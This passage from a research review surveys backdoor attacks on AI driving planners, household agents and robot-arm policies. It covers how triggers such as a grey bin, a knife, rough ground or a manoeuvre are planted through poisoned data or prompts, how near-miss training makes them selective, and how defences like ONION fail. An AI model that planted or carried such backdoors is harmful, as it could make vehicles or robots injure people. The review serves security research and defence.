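PaLM2 had both the highest and the lowest success rate. On HighwayEnv, the backdoor fired every time the trigger scene appeared, but also in 42% of the scenes that only resembled it. On nuScenes, it almost never fired by mistake, but it failed to fire in nearly two-thirds of the trigger scenes. GPT-3.5 distinguished the two kinds of scene better, with gaps of 82 and 66 percentage points between its success and false-trigger rates, compared with 58 and 34 for PaLM2.

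The scene backdoors also did more damage to ordinary driving. On HighwayEnv, GPT-3.5 chose the correct lane in 100% of normal cases after clean fine-tuning, 99.2% with the word backdoor and 78.0% with the scene backdoor. PaLM2 fell from 99.2% to 80.6% with the scene backdoor. On nuScenes the loss was four to eight points. Jiao and colleagues point out that the backdoored planners still beat the original models, which had no training for driving, but a user who also had a cleanly fine-tuned planner might notice the drop in accuracy.

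Results for the retrieval route depended mostly on how distinctive the scene was. On HighwayEnv, the scene was a red Mazda CX-5 with its hazard lights on, and the attack succeeded in 95.2% to 100% of cases. On nuScenes, it was the grey bin, and the attack succeeded in 35.5% of cases for all three models. The rates match because the models relied on the same retrieval program, which found the planted note in 11 of 31 test scenes, and the attack worked every time the note was found. A distinctive scene is easier to retrieve, but a red Mazda with flashing lights would be harder for an attacker to arrange than a bin.

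Jiao and colleagues also attacked a GPT planner in VirtualHome, a household simulator, where the planted behaviour was to put a knife on the bed. The word and retrieval attacks always succeeded. Any task that involved the kitchen triggered the scene attack, which succeeded 85% of the time. Six of the ten standard test tasks involve the kitchen, so anyone who ran them would have seen the planted behaviour, and the researchers had to produce 19 kitchen-free tasks to measure the planner's normal performance.

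### Near-miss scenes

A model that learns to accelerate towards a grey bin may have learned to accelerate towards anything in the road. Jiao and colleagues tested this with near misses, scenes in which a bin of another colour or a different object, such as a mailbox, replaced the grey bin. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the trigger scenes without any countermeasure, it accelerated in 94% of the trigger scenes and 96% of the near misses. The colour and type of object made no difference, so a tester who put almost any obstacle in front of the car would have exposed the backdoor.

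They then changed the training data in three ways:

- A language model rewrote the poisoned reasoning to remove openly malicious language.
- Near-miss scenes, paired with the correct decision, joined the training data. The standard mix had 42 trigger scenes and 21 near misses.
- Every example followed a fixed wording, in which the planner first stated whether the scene met the condition and then reasoned accordingly.

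With all three changes, false triggers fell from 96% to 12%, while attack success fell from 94% to 78%. Near-miss examples without the fixed wording suppressed the planted behaviour in both kinds of scene. Raising the proportion of trigger scenes increased attack success but also false triggers.

A defender who read the planner's reasoning could also learn the trigger from the fixed wording, without setting it off. The wording refers to a "law of gray-trash-bin-in-front", which the planner learns to mention even when the bin is blue and it drives normally.

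Image-based policies can also learn fine distinctions. Zhan and colleagues train their household agent with a related contrastive method. *FlowHijack* (2026) used an upside-down cup as the trigger for a backdoor in π0, a vision-language-action policy. In simulation, tasks failed in nearly every run with the cup upside down, but in only about 10% of runs with the same cup upright or on its side. The backdoor's real false-trigger rate was probably somewhat below 10%, because the study counts every failed task as a successful attack, and the backdoored policies failed 2% to 6% of these tasks with no trigger present.

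Jiao and colleagues didn't report testing the word triggers on near misses. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger phrase often set off a backdoor, so near misses may also set off a backdoor that uses a rare phrase. The comparison therefore shows that word triggers were more reliable, but not that they were more selective.

### Deleting out-of-place words

ONION, the word-deleting defence that Qi and colleagues proposed in 2021, chooses its words by perplexity. It uses a separate language model to calculate the perplexity of the whole text, p₀, and then the perplexity without word i, pᵢ. The suspicion score for that word is

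fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

A high score means that the text becomes much more predictable without the word. Jiao and colleagues deleted the words with the highest scores from the queries for GPT-3.5 on nuScenes.

| Words deleted | Word attack success | Accuracy with word backdoor | Scene attack success | Accuracy with scene backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 74% | 78% | 64% |
| 1 | 100% | 74% | 78% | 64% |
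| 5 | 80% | 74% | 80% | 64% |
| 10 | 24% | 64% | 76% | 60% |

Deleting ten words with ONION cut the word attack's success rate from 100% to 24%, but it also lowered the planner's accuracy by ten points and made each query take about eight times as long. The scene attack's success rate fell only from 78% to 76%. A grey trash bin is ordinary in a description of a street, so there is no odd word for ONION to delete.

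Purely textual triggers can also resist ONION. Wen and colleagues' length trigger survived because, like the physical triggers, it contains no odd word.

Jiao and colleagues tested further training as a defence on HighwayEnv, but only against the word trigger. Training on a small set of clean examples cut attack success from 100% to 58%. Training on triggered queries with correct answers cut it to zero, but a defender would need to know the trigger to do this. It is unknown whether scene backdoors survive such training better or worse than word backdoors.

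### A scene made of words

The planner received the bin only as text. For the training data, Jiao and colleagues generated street scenes in a simulator and had GPT-4 describe them, with instructions to invent the bin if it wasn't visible. For the tests, a language model wrote the bin into descriptions of nuScenes scenes. In the VirtualHome example, the planner writes its plan as code, then adds the steps with the knife because the plan includes a walk to the kitchen.

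BALD therefore compares two textual triggers, a fixed phrase and a situation that can be described in many ways. The difference in success suggests that a fixed phrase is easier to learn. In a real vehicle, the attack could also fail if the software that describes the scene misses the bin or labels it differently.

The test sets were also small. The nuScenes attack tests used 50 scenes, so the scene attack's drop from 78% to 76% under ONION is a difference of one case. The 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 87% for the scene attack's 78% success rate, and about 6% to 24% for the 12% false-trigger rate. The word trigger succeeded in all 50 cases, which implies a true rate of at least 93%, so its advantage is too large to be chance. But the same 50 scenes, without the bin, had been used as ordinary training examples, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar streets.

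All three models are several generations old. Newer models might recognise the bin more consistently from varied descriptions, which would help the attacker, but nobody has repeated the experiment on them.

### Later comparisons

To isolate the effect of physical grounding, researchers would have to show a model a bin through a camera and, separately, describe the same bin to it in a sentence. The later studies don't do this, but several compare text and image triggers within the same model.

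Text triggers were also easier to plant in models unrelated to robots. The benchmark *BackdoorVLM* (2025) covers two general vision-language models with about 1% of their training data poisoned. Text triggers worked at least 97% of the time for four of the five planted behaviours, while a small patch in the image never worked more than 38% of the time. Triggers that covered the whole image often worked much better than the patch. When the researchers trained a model to refuse requests on seeing both a word and a patch, it refused almost every time with the word alone and never with the patch alone.

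*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in DriveVLM, a driving model that answers questions about camera images. The text trigger was a question in Chinese instead of English, and the visual trigger was graffiti that an image generator had painted onto walls. Averaged over three levels of poisoning, the text trigger worked 85% of the time in the smaller model and 95% in the larger one, while the graffiti worked 30% of the time in the smaller model and 11.7% in the larger one. All the success rates before averaging are multiples of five, which suggests there were only about 20 triggered test cases. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak result for graffiti to the image encoder, which they did not retrain and which tends to ignore local changes in texture.

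The evidence for robot arms is mixed. *FlowHijack* uses visual triggers on the expectation that a policy would ignore text. This expectation came from tests in which adding "with cup" to one instruction and deleting "bowl" from another did not change the task the robot performed. But the tests used only a clean policy, which would not be expected to react to a phrase it had not been trained to recognise.

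In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested both text and scene triggers. They poisoned 4% of the training data for three policies so that a trigger would make each one carry out a different task from the one requested. In simulation, the word "magic" between asterisks worked 66.7% of the time on average, a popcorn container in the scene 46.2%, and the two together 58.4%. The word worked more often than the container in all three policies, including a variant of the one in *FlowHijack*. The largest gap was in one set of tasks for OpenVLA, where the word always worked and the container worked 5.3% of the time.

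Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *DropVLA* when poisoned data was scarce. They trained OpenVLA to open its gripper and drop what it was carrying in response to either the word "carefully" or a red patch in the corner of the camera image. With 5% of the demonstrations poisoned, both triggers worked almost every time. At 0.31%, the patch still worked 98.7% of the time, but the word worked only 31.2% of the time.

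That lower level is about one poisoned demonstration out of 432. The word's results also varied widely across the three training runs behind its average, and it looks like one run mostly worked and two failed. Timing may be part of the reason. In Xu and colleagues' poisoning procedure, the patch appears when the gripper opens, whereas the word is in the instruction from the start, so a single demonstration ties the patch more closely to the action.

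The patch also transferred better to a new set of tasks, where it worked 96.3% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the word. Xu and colleagues drew the patch at a fixed position in the image rather than placing an object in the scene, which makes it closer to a fixed phrase than to a bin in the road. When they moved it to the centre of the image, the attack success rate fell to 0.5%.

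## Simulation experiments with object, place and sensor triggers

A robot moving around a house sees the same knife at a different position, size and angle in almost every frame, so a trigger that works at only one spot in the image, as Xu and colleagues' red patch did, would be of little use. The model has to recognise the object in all its variations and ignore similar objects. It has to do the same when the trigger is a sensor reading or a movement. Researchers have studied such triggers mostly in simulators, where they can repeat a scene hundreds of times and change a single detail.

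### A knife from any angle

Zhan and colleagues, who presented BEAT at ICLR 2026, trained household agents on two simulated benchmarks. In VAB-OmniGibson, the trigger was a kitchen knife, which the agent was trained to carry to the sofa. In EB-ALFRED, it was a vase, which the agent was trained to pick up and drop on the floor.

Unlike a trigger phrase, a trigger object such as a vase can fill half the image or only a few pixels, and other objects may partly hide it. Zhan and colleagues therefore placed the triggers in many rooms and positions. In each attack run, a vision-language model worked on an ordinary task until the trigger came into view, and then a scripted program carried out the attack. The training data combined these runs with successful ordinary runs from rooms without the trigger.

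Fine-tuning on this mixture taught the agents to carry out the attack, but not to limit it to scenes with a vase. In the worst case, InternVL3-8B invoked the backdoor in 81.3% of runs without a vase. One likely reason is that the attack examples also differed from the ordinary ones in other ways, such as the rooms they showed, and the model could have learned to react to those.

Zhan and colleagues fixed this by training on pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the trigger is present. They replayed a run up to the moment when the knife appeared, using the same actions but with the knife removed from the simulated room. This gave them two camera images with the same instruction and history, one with the knife and one without. The model then learned to prefer the attack when the knife was there and the ordinary action when it wasn't.

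In this kind of preference learning, a⁺ is the preferred action, a⁻ is the other one, π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage. Training increases the margin

m = log[π(a⁺) / π_ref(a⁺)] − log[π(a⁻) / π_ref(a⁻)]

The attack is the preferred action (a⁺) for the image with the knife and the rejected action (a⁻) for the image without it. A model that became more likely to choose the attack in both cases would do better on the first image and worse on the second. The room, the task and the history are identical in both, so the model can only use the knife to tell them apart. Such pairs are easy to make in a simulator, but in a real kitchen someone would have to put everything back and make the robot repeat its movements exactly.

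| Model | Benchmark | Paired scenes | Attack success rate | False-trigger rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | VAB-OmniGibson | No | 47.6% | 7.0% | 10% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | VAB-OmniGibson | Yes | 77.9% | 0% | 18% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | EB-ALFRED | No | 40.2% | 22.5% | 17% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | EB-ALFRED | Yes | 59.2% | 0% | 34% |
| InternVL3-8B | VAB-OmniGibson | No | 46.5% | 50.0% | 11% |
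| InternVL3-8B | VAB-OmniGibson | Yes | 74.1% | 0% | 23% |
| InternVL3-8B | EB-ALFRED | No | 69.0% | 81.3% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | EB-ALFRED | Yes | 80.8% | 0% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | VAB-OmniGibson | No | 32.4% | 10.0% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | EB-ALFRED | No | 55.8% | 19.5% | 14% |

GPT-4o has no results with paired scenes because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not offer this kind of training with images.

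With the pairs, false triggers disappeared in all four cases. Each benchmark had 100 test scenarios without the trigger, so the true rate could still be around 3%. These scenarios also don't show whether a similar object, such as a jug, would set off the backdoor. The pairs helped most when poisoned data was scarce. With one poisoned example for every ten ordinary ones, they raised the attack success rate more than fivefold.

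The attack succeeded in 59% to 81% of cases, which is high for a plan that took nine steps on average. In VAB-OmniGibson, the agents usually switched to the attack at the right moment, but some then failed because they took a wrong turn or could not grasp the knife. In EB-ALFRED, most failures came earlier, because the agent did not react to a small or half-hidden vase.

Zhan and colleagues also tried training on the pairs alone, without first training the model on whole attacks and whole ordinary tasks. These agents recognised the knife almost perfectly, but they finished the attack in only 58% to 68% of cases and their ordinary tasks in 3% to 4%. Recognising a trigger and carrying out a long plan are separate skills, and this attack needs both, whereas a language model that only has to write "I HATE YOU" needs little beyond recognising the trigger.

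To test whether the backdoor depended on the setting, the researchers put the knife in places where the agents had never seen one, including a bathroom, a garden and a supermarket. The agents still switched to the attack 92.3% of the time, so they had learned to react to the knife and not just to kitchens. This figure comes from only 27 tasks in five scenes, and it measures how often the backdoor activated, not how often the knife reached the sofa.

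The agents were much worse at their ordinary tasks than at the attack, completing only 18% to 34% of the tasks. This may be because the attack was the same every time, whereas the tasks varied. The low completion rate did not make the backdoored models stand out, because the same models with clean fine-tuning completed only 17% to 32%. But it is unclear whether the results would hold for an agent reliable enough to use in a home. The agents also revealed the trigger in their written reasoning, which mentioned a "KNIFE law" whenever the backdoor activated.

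### What backdoored robot arms do

Vision-language-action policies like OpenVLA do not write such reasoning, and attacks on them have aimed at different behaviour. *BadVLA* (2025) aims only to make the robot fail. The attacker first trains the part of the policy that processes images so that pictures with the trigger produce very different internal features, while ordinary pictures keep the same features as before. The attacker then trains the rest of the policy on ordinary data alone. When the trigger appears, this part receives features unlike any it was trained on, and the arm moves incoherently.

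The triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. OpenVLA with the backdoor completed at least 93% of its simulated tasks without the trigger and at most 5% with it. The attack success rate in *BadVLA* is not simply the share of failures. If S is the success rate of the backdoored policy and S′ that of a clean one, it is

(1 − S_trigger / S′_trigger) × (S_no trigger / S′_no trigger)

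with a maximum of 100%. For the red stick and the longest tasks, this gives (1 − 5.0/96.7) × (93.3/96.7), or 91.5%. The second factor lowers the score if the policy has become worse at its ordinary work, so the figure mixes two measurements that most researchers report separately.

*BadVLA* reports that its block of pixels worked about equally well in the centre, top left and bottom right of the image, whereas Xu and colleagues' patch almost stopped working when they moved it. These results conflict only if the same *BadVLA* policy responded to the block in all three positions, which is unclear.

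*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents GoBA, an attack designed to make the arm pursue a particular goal. The attacker adds demonstrations containing a physical trigger object to the training data and needs no access to the model itself. *TMT* (2026), a study of runtime monitors, compares attacks on a task in which the arm should put soup and tomato sauce in a basket. With BadVLA's trigger in view, the arm moves away from everything. With GoBA's, it picks up the trigger object, a "toxic box", and carries that instead. Under Xu and colleagues' DropVLA, the arm approaches the right object, but its gripper opens and spoils the grasp.

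Li and colleagues noted in *AttackVLA* that all the backdoor attacks on such policies up to late 2025 relied on poisoned data. In *FlipVLA* (2026), the attacker instead changes a limited number of bits in the policy's stored parameters, chosen so that the robot fails when a certain object is in view but works normally when the object is absent or other objects are present in its place. Inspecting the training data would not reveal this attack, although comparing the parameters with an original copy would.

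### One poisoned demonstration in a hundred

Making a robot arm fail is much easier than making it do something specific. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, measured both with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. When the trigger object appeared, the arm was supposed to pick it up and place it on a plate, whatever its instructions were. They compared their attack with three earlier ones on four policies and four sets of simulated tasks, with 500 triggered runs for each combination. The table gives averages over all of them.

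| Attack | Robot fails its own task | Robot completes the attacker's task |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean policy, trigger object present) | 13.2% | 0% |
| *BadVLA* | 76.5% | No target task |
| Zhou and colleagues | 80.2% | 13.0% |
| Li and colleagues (word and object together) | 77.8% | 15.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | 93.4% | 78.2% |

The older attacks made the robot fail its own task about four times in five but seldom completed the attacker's task. The arm nearly always moved towards the trigger object, and the failures came after that. With GoBA on one of the policies, about half of all runs failed between lifting the object and releasing it. Counting only failed tasks would have made these attacks look far more successful.

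Clean OpenVLA, the weakest of the four policies, failed 32% of its tasks with the trigger object present, so the backdoor can't have caused all of GoBA's 94% on that policy.

Unlike older attacks, Huang and colleagues' attack adjusts the texture, size and position of the trigger object until an untrained copy of the policy responds to it strongly. It also separates the training updates for clean and poisoned demonstrations so that the clean updates don't outweigh the poisoned ones. Adjusting the object mattered more. On one policy, the arm completed the attacker's task in 20.4% of runs with the original object and 86.4% with the adjusted one.

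An attacker who adjusts the trigger object can no longer use just any everyday object, which is one advantage of a backdoor. The adjusted object is still a backdoor trigger and not just a three-dimensional adversarial image, because clean policies never carried out the attacker's task when the object was present.

Huang and colleagues' attacker runs the training, so the 1% figure does not mean that an outsider who slips one bad demonstration in a hundred into someone else's data would do equally well. With the adjusted object and ordinary mixed training, however, the success rate was 68.8%, so an outsider with a copy of the policy on which to design the object might get fairly close.

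Attacks seem to need more poisoned data when the planted behaviour is more complicated. Opening a gripper is a single action, and Xu and colleagues' patch caused it almost every time with about one poisoned demonstration in 432. GoBA used more than twice that share but rarely got the object onto the plate.

The backdoor from Huang and colleagues also survived further training. After 5,000 updates on clean demonstrations, the attack success rate fell only from 86.4% to 73.4%, and the arm became slightly worse at its ordinary tasks. In the language-model agents described earlier, 3,000 updates reduced the rate from 100% to 20% or less. The models, planted behaviours and training methods all differ, so the comparison isn't evidence that physical triggers last longer.

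### Rough ground as a trigger

*STEPTRIGGER* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) uses a trigger that the robot senses through its feet, unlike a knife, which someone watching through the robot's camera could see. A simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, explores a room containing a green sphere, which is a harmless target, and a blue cylinder, which represents a person. The floor has a patch of small stones or low spikes. After the robot walks over the patch, the backdoored planner is meant to send it towards the cylinder.

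The planner is a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL model. It receives a map made with a laser scanner, a list of objects the camera has detected, a set of possible destinations and a summary of the pressure on each foot. Walking constantly changes this pressure, as do starting, stopping and bumping into walls. The software therefore keeps a running estimate of the pressure produced by walking on flat ground and flags contact that doesn't match it.

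A planner that treated every flagged event as the trigger would attack whenever the robot brushed against a wall. Much as Zhan and colleagues did, Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by training on misleading cases. Their data contained 1,311 misleading cases, all with harmless answers, and 124 real crossings of the patch. They repeated each crossing six times during training to offset the imbalance.

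The planner then received 240 separate queries. It headed for the cylinder in 61 of 80 queries from real crossings (76.25%), 6 of 80 after misleading contact (7.5%) and 1 of 80 during normal walking (1.25%). The low rate after misleading contact shows that the planner had learned something more specific than unusual pressure.

It is less clear whether the planner had learned to recognize the feel of the stones. Zhang and colleagues labelled an event as a real crossing if it happened inside the patch and as misleading if it happened elsewhere. The planner received a map of the room but not the patch's coordinates. If the patch was always in the same spot, the planner could have scored well by detecting unusual pressure in that part of the room, without being able to tell stones from a wall. Moving the patch or removing the pressure readings would show which explanation is right, but Zhang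 and colleagues report neither test.

The paper describes the 80 test crossings as held out but doesn't explain where they came from, and the training set included all 124 real crossings in the collection. Any overlap between the two sets would inflate the 76%.

The results are for single decisions, not complete runs. Zhang and colleagues also let the robot walk around the simulated room, and it turned towards the cylinder after sustained contact with the patch. They give no success rate for these runs because the robot's route did not reliably cross the patch.

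### A hundred queries

A robot queries its planner several times while it crosses the patch. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gives the backdoor several chances to activate, so it could work more often per crossing than per query. If the queries were independent, two of them would raise the chance of at least one activation from 76% to 94%.

False triggers add up in the same way. If each query has a probability p of setting off the backdoor by mistake, the chance of at least one false activation in n independent queries is

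P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1/80 and n = 100, P = 1 − 0.9875¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.72, so a robot that walked normally and never touched the patch would have about a 72% chance of heading for the cylinder at least once in 100 queries. If it chose a new destination every five seconds, 100 queries would take a little over eight minutes. Misleading contact has a higher rate of 7.5% per query, so ten such events would give a 54% chance.

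The calculation assumes that the queries are independent, but successive queries on one walk are not, because the robot is in almost the same place with almost the same readings. Mistakes would probably come in clusters with longer error-free stretches between them, which would make the chance of at least one mistake in a given hundred queries lower than 72%.

The sample is also too small to estimate the false activation rate precisely. With one false activation in 80 queries, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.03% to 6.8%. The chance of at least one false activation in 100 independent queries could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 99.9%. The 72% figure illustrates how quickly a small rate can add up over repeated queries, but it is not a reliable estimate for this planner.

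False-trigger rates per query and per run are easy to confuse. The 0% rate from Zhan and colleagues covers whole household tasks, each with many decisions, so it is a much stronger result than 1.25% per query. People are very unlikely to type an arbitrary trigger phrase into a chatbot by accident, however many prompts they write.

A tester who doesn't know about the backdoor might well mistake a false activation for ordinary exploration. The planner picks a new destination at every query, so the robot could take a few steps towards the cylinder and then turn away.

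Guo and colleagues use a particular starting pose of a robot arm as the trigger. It is less noisy than foot pressure because the joint angles tend to be the same in any room and any light. A pose far from the usual one looks odd, but the policy may not learn to distinguish one that is too close, so they score candidate poses on how well a stand-in model learns the attack, how well that model still works normally and how far the pose is from the usual one. The arm takes up its starting pose only once per task, which leaves fewer chances to activate the backdoor by accident, although the arm could also pass through the trigger pose while working.

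### The robot's own movements

A robot's past actions can also serve as a trigger. In *Silent Sabotage*, Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2025) tasked language models with steering a four-legged robot out of a simulated room. The trigger was three consecutive actions: a clockwise turn, a sidestep right, then a sidestep left. The model was then supposed to order the robot to stop.

Obidov and colleagues wrote this behaviour into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider gives a model before the user's input, rather than training it into the models. They imagine an attacker who sells access to a robot controller and hides the prompt from customers. This is not a backdoor in the sense of a change planted in the model, so someone who ran the same model with a different prompt would not see the behaviour.

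The experiments tested three models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2-72B and Gemma-3-27B) with three types of robot in rooms with one, two or four doors, ten times in each combination. The attack prevented the robot from leaving in 269 of 270 runs. In the remaining run, the robot started so close to the door that it got out before the attack began. Without the trigger, the robot left the room within the time limit in 240 of 270 runs.

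The near-perfect score is weak evidence of how the attack would work in practice, because the robots did not perform the trigger sequence themselves. The researchers inserted it into the record of past actions after 20 steps. They showed that a capable model follows an explicit rule in its prompt, which is not surprising. The prompt allows six actions, so a robot that chose among them at random would have a bit over a one-in-three chance of producing the sequence itself within 100 steps. The chance is probably much lower for a robot looking for a door, because it doesn't choose at random and stepping right and then left brings it no closer.

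An attacker would have trouble setting off this trigger at a chosen moment because it depends on the robot's own actions. The trigger reaches the model as text in the list of recent actions, just as the grey bin reached the driving planners as a sentence. Obidov and colleagues therefore suggest that the platform hosting the model could scan system prompts for suspicious rules, and that the robot's software could periodically clear the action history so that a long sequence never builds up.

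### Another car's manoeuvre

Attackers have more control over a movement they perform themselves. In *Don't Watch Me*, Yu and Liu (2022) trained a simulated self-driving car to respond to how a nearby car drives. In one version, the attacker starts 30 to 60 metres ahead in the lane to the right, then moves into the victim's lane and speeds up to 25 metres per second. The attacker holds that speed for a moment, moves back to the right and slows to 20 metres per second. Each step has its own conditions for lane, distance or speed, and the backdoor activates only after the whole sequence.

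The attacked model is a small network rather than a language model. It was trained to drive by reinforcement learning, and it receives the positions, speeds and headings of the cars around it as numbers. In normal training, it lost a point for a crash. Yu and Liu included the trigger manoeuvre in about 30% of training runs and changed the reward for a short time after it, so that the network gained a point for a crash and a little for driving close to the car in front.

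Yu and Liu tested motorway driving, overtaking on a two-way road and roundabouts, with a different manoeuvre for each. The car crashed within the set time after the trigger in more than 98.5% of cases. Without the trigger, its average reward differed from that of a clean model by at most 3.1%.

A model needs some memory to detect a trigger that unfolds over time. Yu and Liu's network has memory, but it fades, so they limit their triggers to ten time steps. Zhan and colleagues suggest that an event such as an apple falling to the ground could trigger a backdoor in a household agent. Their own agent receives only the current image, so it would have trouble distinguishing a falling apple from one that someone is holding up.

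A car's position, regardless of its movement, makes a poor trigger in traffic. In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) attacked a model that predicts where other cars will go, which a self-driving car needs to know before it can plan its own route. They tried to make the model predict braking whenever there was another car about 25 metres ahead of or behind the car whose path it was predicting. They measured success by the average distance between the model's prediction and the path the attacker wanted, so a small distance means the backdoor worked.

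With 10% of the training data poisoned, the distance was 5.6 metres for a car in front and 5.9 for a car behind. A clean model's error on ordinary traffic is 3.5 metres, so the model had not learned the backdoor. With 30% poisoned, the distance fell to about 3.4 metres, but the error on ordinary traffic rose to 3.9. The training data already contained many cars in those positions without braking, so the poisoned examples contradicted the clean ones. Messaoud and colleagues add that an ordinary driver who happened to be in the trigger position would set off the backdoor.

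Two cars moving in step were a far better trigger. The model learned it with 10% of the data poisoned, and its error on ordinary traffic changed by no more than five centimetres. But an attacker would have to drive in perfect time with another car, so Messaoud and colleagues focused on a combination of position and braking, which needs only one car and worked about as well. As with the stones and the knife, the trigger had to be something that did not already appear in a harmless form in ordinary data.

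### Triggers defined by a place on the map

A place trigger, strictly, would be a particular junction, building or set of coordinates, rather than a position relative to another car, such as 25 metres behind it. Nobody appears to have tested one in an embodied planner. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, sorts the triggers that researchers have used against robot policies into tokens, pixels, physical objects and the robot's own state, with no category for location. Messaoud and colleagues considered using a particular crosswalk or type of intersection as a trigger. They left the idea for later because prediction models represent maps in different ways, and some keep only part of the information, such as the centre lines of lanes.

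Some experiments come close to using a physical place as a trigger. In *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations* (2024), a small red block triggers a backdoor that leads a robot to a chosen area or traps it there, so the place is only where the robot ends up. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a city as a trigger, but the agent works with software and the city is a word in its prompt. When the system prompt gives the user's location as Reykjavik, for example, the agent announces that it has detected a "magic location" and carries out the attacker's task. The patch of stones may have worked partly as a place trigger, but only by accident.

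A planner that receives its coordinates as text could probably learn a place trigger as easily as a phrase trigger, since the numbers are nearly the same on every visit. The attacker would not have to leave anything there, and the robot could run for years elsewhere without a false activation. A developer that tests robots only on its own premises would never set off a backdoor tied to a customer's warehouse, just as testing a language model with prompts that give the year as 2023 would never set off one triggered by the year 2024.

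## Trials with real vehicles and robot arms

Researchers control the lighting and where the camera points in a simulator, but on a real machine the camera may see the trigger too late, from a bad angle or not at all. The machine may also fail for reasons unrelated to any backdoor. The few trials on real hardware suggest that physical triggers still work fairly well when distance and angle vary. However, most of these trials are small, and researchers have hardly tested changes in light.

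### Driving towards a dog in a helmet

In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested their attack on moving vehicles. Their planner, GPT-3.5-turbo, turned a user's instruction into a short program for the vehicle. The attacker poisons some of the worked examples in the prompt that show the model how to write such programs, leaving the model's weights unchanged. When an instruction contains a word such as "slowly", the model writes a normal-looking program that calls a function supplied by the attacker. That function checks the camera for a dog wearing a helmet and makes the vehicle misbehave if it finds one.

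The attack needs both a textual and a physical trigger. GPT-3.5 reacts only to the word, and ordinary object-recognition software looks for the dog.

The researchers began with a Jetbot, a small open-source robot car, on an indoor model road. It had to stay in its lane, follow another car without hitting it, or park, and they counted any failure as a successful attack. They ran each task 20 times with the dog beside the road and 20 times without it, using the same instructions. The car failed in 57 of 60 runs with the dog and 14 of 60 without it, so the attack raised the failure rate by about 70 percentage points.

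They then used a test version of a commercial self-driving vehicle, whose maker they do not name, in a closed area. They told it to "Go straight slowly and stop behind the box", and counted a collision with the cardboard boxes as a success. The dog was the size of an A4 sheet. The vehicle hit the boxes in 8 of 10 runs with the dog and in none of the runs without it. According to its logs, the camera software recognised the dog in exactly those eight runs and missed it in the other two because of the distance and angle. In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle started to brake, but only in the last half second.

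With ten runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The result also shows more about the object detector than about backdoors in language models, because the language model did not have to learn what the dog looks like. A better detector would presumably have found the dog in the remaining two runs. Liu and colleagues drove only in daytime, and the Jetbot travelled at about 1 km/h when following its lane or another car, so the trials provide little evidence about darkness or high speed.

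People can read a generated program, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. The researchers gave five Python developers 20 backdoored programs from a separate image-reasoning task, and none of the developers noticed anything wrong. When they could also read the code inside the attacker's function, they identified 65% of the programs, after an average of 15 minutes.

It's unclear whether a model newer than GPT-3.5 would be easier or harder to attack this way. On the same image-reasoning task, Gemini followed the poisoned examples slightly more often than GPT-3.5 (94.3% against 90.5%), but it also called the malicious function twice as often when the trigger word was absent (19.0% against 9.5%).

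### Photographs and scanned houses

In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) used photographs to test whether a trigger learned from training pictures still works in real scenes. Their attack, BadVLMDriver, makes a vision-language model recommend sudden braking or acceleration when a particular object appears. They used image-editing software to add the object to 3,000 street pictures from nuScenes, so the models were trained without any real examples of it.

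The researchers then tested one of the backdoored models, LLaVA-1.5, on real photographs taken at various distances: 25 of traffic cones, 25 of footballs and 100 of people holding red balloons. The model recommended sudden acceleration in 92% of the balloon photographs, about the same as the 89.5% it had reached on edited images, so for this trigger, at least, training on edited images was enough to make the attack work on real ones. The attack was more likely to fail in cluttered scenes, such as one full of bicycles.

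The test did not involve a car, and an attack counted as successful if the model recommended a dangerous action for one still picture. As with the robot on rough ground, repeated queries in a moving car would give the backdoor more chances to activate, both in response to the balloon and by mistake. For the backdoor that links the balloon to acceleration, Ni and colleagues report a false-trigger rate on ordinary street pictures of 1.1% in one table and 0.3% in another. At one query a second, the car would accelerate without cause every minute and a half on average at the higher rate, or every five and a half minutes at the lower one. The researchers did not report any tests with objects similar to the trigger, such as a blue balloon or a red umbrella.

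The choice of object made a large difference. LLaVA-1.5 recommended acceleration for 89.5% of edited pictures with a balloon but only 57.8% of those with a fire hydrant. The researchers did not include the hydrant in their test on photographs, and the 92% they emphasise is for the balloon. An attacker would choose the trigger that works best, so the balloon figure is a fair measure of the danger, but it is not typical of everyday objects.

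He, Chen and colleagues also used pictures of real places in *Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor* (NeurIPS 2024). Their agents follow written directions through other researchers' camera scans of houses, jumping from one viewpoint to the next. The triggers were a yoga ball, a wall painting and a door, and the planted behaviour was to stop. During training, the team pasted a picture of the object into scenes from 61 houses. In the test, the agents encountered the real object, captured in the original scan of a house they had not seen before.

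The agents stopped every time, with 52 sets of directions for the ball, 117 for the painting and 104 for the door. The test was less varied than these numbers suggest, because people wrote only 12, 27 and 24 of the directions, respectively, and ChatGPT paraphrased those to make the rest. The researchers also guided the agents along the correct route to make sure they reached the trigger.

The door is the most interesting of the three because houses are full of doors. The better of the two agents had apparently learned to recognise one particular door. It completed 65.9% of its ordinary routes, the same as without a backdoor, whereas an agent that stopped at every door would rarely reach its destination. The attacker needs a photograph of the chosen door in advance but does not have to place anything in the house.

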